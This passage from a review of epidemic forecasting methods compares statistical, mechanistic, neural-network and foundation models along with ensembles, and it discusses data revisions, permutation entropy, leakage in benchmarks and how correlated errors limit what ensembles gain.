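On admissions, the best single model was TinyLSTM, a recurrent network deliberately kept very small. PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, had 38% higher error. On influenza-like illness, PatchTST was the best single model without pretraining. A large network has more parameters to fit, so with three winters of data it can easily fit the peculiarities of one winter as if they were a general pattern. However, a three-year series leaves little data for testing, so the ranking on admissions may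 itself depend on one winter.

The illness data also show how the horizon changes the order. These are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos-T5-base | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| LSTM, one week at a time | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| LSTM, all four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.735 |
| PatchTST | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.627 |

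ARIMA ties with one of the LSTM networks at one week and is the worst of all the models at four weeks. Comparing the two LSTM rows isolates one reason rankings change with the forecast horizon. The first version forecasts one week, treats that forecast as data and uses it to forecast the next week. If it overestimates growth by 5% every week, its forecast will be 22% too high after four weeks. The second version forecasts all four weeks directly. It is worse at one week but avoids some of the accumulated error.

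### Late and revised counts

Data revisions hurt methods that rely on the latest count, and they can differ greatly between diseases in the same country. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), real-time estimates of COVID-19 admissions were too high in most rounds of reporting, probably because the data were repeatedly revised. Influenza and RSV counts were much more stable. The largest errors came near the peaks, when real-time estimates still indicated growth. A trend forecast based on such data would keep rising after the epidemic had peaked.

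How much this matters overall is less certain. *Reporting delays* (2023) estimates that correcting COVID-19 data for delays could cut the forecast error of a simple compartmental model by up to 50%, but that is the best case for one model. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis by phase without the weeks whose counts had been revised and found essentially the same results. Revisions to the outcomes are therefore unlikely to have caused the poor scores in weeks when counts were rising, although some of the remaining forecasts could have started from faulty data.

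A method's performance also depends on whether there is an earlier signal to forecast from. COVID-19 deaths follow reported cases by some weeks, so teams could use current cases to forecast deaths. They had no comparably reliable signal for cases, and most teams beat the baseline for deaths but not for state-level cases.

### Changes in behaviour

A mechanistic model makes assumptions about how people mix, and it can fail badly if they change their behaviour. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of forecasting with the same transmission equations. One was an ordinary mechanistic model, which simulates many epidemics and keeps those that resemble the data. The other was a physics-informed neural network, whose training penalises any departure from the equations so that it learns to approximate their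 solutions.

They tried both on deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave and on two simulated epidemics with different values of R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

| | Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | Simulated, R₀ = 2.0 | London, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model, WIS / baseline's WIS | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
| Neural network, WIS / baseline's WIS | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
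| Mechanistic model, coverage of 90% intervals | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Neural network, coverage of 90% intervals | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The mechanistic model was better on the simulated data and the neural network was better in London. But in London both were far worse than a simple baseline, so the network's win there gives an agency no reason to use it. The simulated epidemics followed the same equations as the models. London went into lockdown, but Rama and colleagues left interventions and behaviour out of both models to keep the comparison simple.

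The network's intervals in the simulations may be narrow mainly because of how Rama and colleagues fitted it. They assumed a Poisson distribution, under which the count in a week with 100,000 expected infections typically varies by about 0.3%, but they had generated the data with random variation of about 10%. They fitted the mechanistic model without assuming a Poisson distribution, so part of the difference between the two models could come from the fitting procedure.

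### Permutation entropy and its limits

If some outbreaks are simply harder to predict than others, it would help to measure this before choosing a method. Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, used permutation entropy, which depends only on the order of nearby values:

1. Take every run of d consecutive counts.
2. Record the order of the counts in each run. With d = 3 there are six possible orders, such as "lowest, middle, highest".
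3. Calculate the share p of runs that have each order.
4. Compute H = −Σ p log p / log(d!).

H is 0 if every run has the same order and 1 if all orders are equally common. Predictability is 1 − H.

The ten-week outbreak above has eight three-week runs. Four rise throughout, three fall throughout, and one rises and then falls below its starting point. These patterns make up 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 of the runs, so H is 0.54 and predictability is 0.46.

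Scarpino and Petri applied the measure to weekly US data on nine diseases. Most single outbreaks were quite predictable, but predictability fell as the series got longer, because a longer series mixes periods with different patterns, which raises the entropy. A model can still learn from each period, so a longer record can improve forecasts. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one network's error fell from 0.58 to 0.43 when it had 20 years of influenza-like illness data instead of three.

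For measles in Texas before vaccination, the entropy of one-year windows was sometimes close to that of pure noise and sometimes to that of a regular wave. Scarpino and Petri suggest that mechanistic models should do better in the regular periods and purely statistical forecasts in the noisy ones. This is a reasonable guess, but they inferred it from the entropy and did not test it by comparing forecasts.

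The measure does not reflect the size of changes. If the peak in the example were 3,800 cases instead of 380, the entropy would stay the same because every run would keep its order, although almost no forecaster would have expected such a peak. Scarpino and Petri found similar results with a version that accounts for size.

Permutation entropy also depends partly on surveillance. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* reports that, for eight diseases, the entropy rose when the researchers kept only a sample of the infections. Smaller counts are noisier relative to their size, and noise changes the order of neighbouring weeks. Scarpino and Petri saw entropy rise after measles vaccination began and argued that the fall in cases couldn't explain it, because the measure ignores magnitude. Some of the rise could still have come from the smaller counts alone, though vaccination may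 well have changed the pattern of outbreaks too.

A different entropy measure did no better at predicting which city would be harder to forecast in the dengue challenge. Johansson and colleagues calculated how evenly past outcomes were spread over the possible answers. San Juan's outcomes were spread about as evenly as those in Iquitos, or more evenly, which should have made San Juan no easier to forecast, yet teams scored higher there. San Juan had 23 seasons of data and Iquitos 13, and the two cities also had different histories of dengue.

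### How much of a win comes from the method

Two forecasts differ in more than the name of the method. The comparisons in this section varied widely in how much they controlled for the other differences.

| Comparison | The same for every forecast | Different between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | Target and deadlines | Method, data, tuning, team, weeks covered |
| Johansson and colleagues | Target, deadlines, dengue history | Method, extra data, tuning, team |
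| Jafari and colleagues | Team, test data | Method, pretraining, tuning |
| Rama and colleagues | Team, data, equations | Method, fitting procedure |
| Oidtman and colleagues | Team, data, fitting procedure | Assumptions about Zika |

In *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021) built 16 models of the 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Colombia, one for each combination of four assumptions about travel, two about how the environment affects transmission, and two about how often the virus entered the country. They then calculated which models would have deserved the most weight in an ensemble as the epidemic progressed.

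Models that included travel between regions should have received most of the weight early and late in the epidemic. Around the peak, models without travel did better because they underestimated cases by a smaller margin than the models with travel overestimated them. The same team had fitted all the models to the same data, so the assumption about travel must have caused the change in rank. An agency could not have used these weights at the time, because they were calculated from the outcomes.

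Lopez and colleagues could not make this kind of inference. The best model in their evaluation, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team chose by hand every week. Its success could have come from any of the models, their data or the team's judgement. Its forecasts also stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so we don't know how accurate it would have been in the hardest weeks.

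The dengue results have the same problem. After allowing for city, season and forecast date, Johansson and colleagues found that mechanistic approaches scored 0.65 lower on the log score than statistical ones, which means they typically gave about half as much probability to the outcome that occurred. Models with climate data scored 0.14 lower than those without. These differences describe the models that 16 teams built, and a better mechanistic model or a better use of climate data could still have scored best.

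Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. *influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* tested different settings of a single forecasting system. No combination was clearly best for all types of influenza data, and the setting for scaling the data affected accuracy most. A researcher who copied the settings from one data source to another could wrongly conclude that the system itself does not transfer. Experience also makes a difference, as the ten-season FluSight review showed.

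### Do newer models travel better?

Developers of foundation models hope that a model trained on enough different series will work almost anywhere. Two such models led on most datasets in the benchmark by Panja and colleagues, but *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in epidemiology. It compared Amazon's model of the same name with the RespiCast hub's ensemble in 31 European countries, using 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026. Without special training on respiratory disease, the model was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better beyond that. It improved further when it forecast all the countries together, so that a rise in one could inform the forecast for another.

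This is impressive because the RespiCast ensemble had beaten its component models in most countries, but the result comes from a test on past data. If Chronos-2 used counts that countries had corrected after the hub's deadlines, part of its lead could be leakage, as it was for Google's COVID-19 model. Most of the forecast dates came before Chronos-2's release in October 2025, so its pretraining data may be contaminated. Ansari and colleagues also report the median score ratio, which would not reveal a few very bad weeks. Submitting Chronos-2 to the hub for a winter would resolve most of these doubts.

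Older Chronos models did poorly in the influenza study by Jafari and colleagues. The best was competitive one week ahead but had 73% more error than PatchTST at four weeks. The older versions forecast step by step, while Chronos-2 produces the whole forecast at once, which may help explain its better results at longer horizons. Jafari and colleagues also trained PatchTST, but not Chronos, on influenza data, so the models differed in training data as well as design. A conclusion about "foundation models" drawn from one version may not apply to the next.

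In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the most accurate method was MultiFoundationCore, which combines several pretrained models. They developed it and probably knew how to tune it better than the methods they compared it with. They tested only point forecasts.

The researchers also conclude that pretraining helps most when the pretraining data are closely related to influenza. But pretraining PatchTST on influenza admissions cut its error by 6%, while pretraining it on M4, a general collection of business, economic and other series, cut it by 5%. For iTransformer, another model, pretraining on COVID-19 deaths slightly increased the error, while pretraining on road traffic slightly reduced it. The admissions series covers only about the latest three seasons and the test period appears to be at least two years long, so the two probably overlap. Unless the researchers removed the overlapping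 weeks before pretraining, the small advantage of admissions data could come from leakage.

Jafari and colleagues also tested models in regions they had not trained on. The table gives the errors one week ahead.

| | Later weeks in the same regions | Unseen regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| Chronos-T5-base | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |

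The LSTM was slightly more accurate than PatchTST in familiar regions and clearly less accurate in new ones. Chronos was not trained on any of the regions, so its larger error in the test on new regions must mean that this test was harder. PatchTST's error increased by less than Chronos's, so there is no sign that unfamiliarity with the regions reduced its accuracy, though it probably reduced the LSTM's.

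Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiGuard*, found that the foundation model with the lowest scaled error was Toto 2.0 in China and Moirai 2.0 in the United States. They write that these two models and Chronos-2 were consistently the top three in both countries, but in their table Moirai 2.0 is fifth of six in China. The two datasets also measured different things. The Chinese data were the shares of tests that were positive for five respiratory pathogens, and the US data were case counts for ten notifiable diseases. The result therefore shows that ranks can change between datasets, but it can't show that China and the United States need different models.

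EpiGuard itself is a warning system that chooses a model for each series from a pool of more than 30, based on the latest few weeks. Wei and colleagues see the changing ranks as an argument for this approach. Their scores give it little support:

| | China | United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard, choosing a model each time | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Toto 2.0 every time | 1.34 | 0.94 | 1.14 |

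Choosing a model each time was no better on average than always using Toto 2.0. This would be expected if the model that performs best out of 30 over a few weeks often ranks first by chance.

Some developers instead train on simulated epidemics. *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated data, reports that the forecasting model Mantis was trained only on such simulations and that agencies in several countries now use it. Training only on simulations avoids one problem with testing foundation models, because no real outbreak can be in the training data. But use by agencies is not evidence of accuracy, and the London results suggest that a method that forecasts simulated epidemics well may not do the same for real ones.

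The evidence on a similar model, CAPE, conflicts. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025), which introduced CAPE, reports that it beat general foundation models even without further training. But in the tests by Wei and colleagues, CAPE had a higher scaled error than all six general models in both countries. Those models ran inside EpiGuard, which may have helped them, and several were newer than the ones CAPE was originally compared with.

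### Why ensembles are steady

An ensemble avoids having to know in advance which conditions will apply. Averaging the flat and trend forecasts from the start of this section gives these total errors:

| | 1 week ahead | 3 weeks ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 330 | 840 | 1,170 |
| Trend | 170 | 880 | 1,050 |
| Average of the two | 210 | 740 | 950 |

The average of the two forecasts ranks second at one week, first at three weeks and first overall. Its error is never larger than that of the worse forecast, and it does best when one forecast is too high and the other too low.

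For Zika, too, an equally weighted ensemble had a better average score than each of the 16 models for the week and size of the peak and the start of the epidemic. Some individual models beat it by up to 1% early in the epidemic, and by about 10% for the timing of the peak in some regions near the Caribbean coast. In the dengue challenge, the ensemble was the only forecast that did better on every target than giving every outcome equal probability. For COVID-19 cases, the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, which is also an ensemble, were the only forecasts at least as good as the baseline in every state and territory.

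The size of the gain depends on how similar the models' errors are. Suppose N unbiased models have the same typical error, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. Then

typical error of the average / typical error of one model = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 28 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
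| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, combining five models achieves most of the possible reduction in error, and adding more can't bring the total reduction above 23%.

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* reports an average correlation of 0.60 among a subset of the COVID-19 hub's case models, and 0.82 within the three groups of most similar models. The paper contrasts the hub's ensemble for deaths, which improved on the baseline by 34%, with a theoretical improvement of 97% from averaging 28 independent models that are each only 5% better than the baseline. The 97% should be 82%. The paper divides the error by 28, but averaging divides the variance of the errors by 28, so the typical error falls only by a factor of √28.

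The argument about correlation still holds, and the formula fits the hub's record well. The median model for deaths had 0.87 times the baseline's error. For 28 models with a correlation of 0.6, the formula multiplies that by 0.78, giving an expected ensemble error of 0.68 times the baseline's. The actual error was 0.66 times the baseline's. The match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and real models differ in quality. But it suggests that the ensemble did about as well as an average of such similar models could.

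Shared errors hurt an ensemble most when something new happens. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every model makes, such as misjudging how fast a new variant spreads. When the CDC published its last COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread, the ensemble had its worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the period. In most places, the outcome was outside its 95% interval at every horizon.

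A hub can therefore gain more from an unusual model than from another accurate one. Suppose an ensemble has a typical error of 10. Model P has the same typical error, and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the ensemble's. Model Q has a typical error of 12, but the correlation is only 0.3. Averaging the ensemble with P reduces the error to 9.7, while averaging it with Q reduces it to 8.9. Q would still rank below P if hubs ranked models only by their own error. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* proposes that hubs also publish how much each model improves the ensemble, a measure that would rank Q above P.
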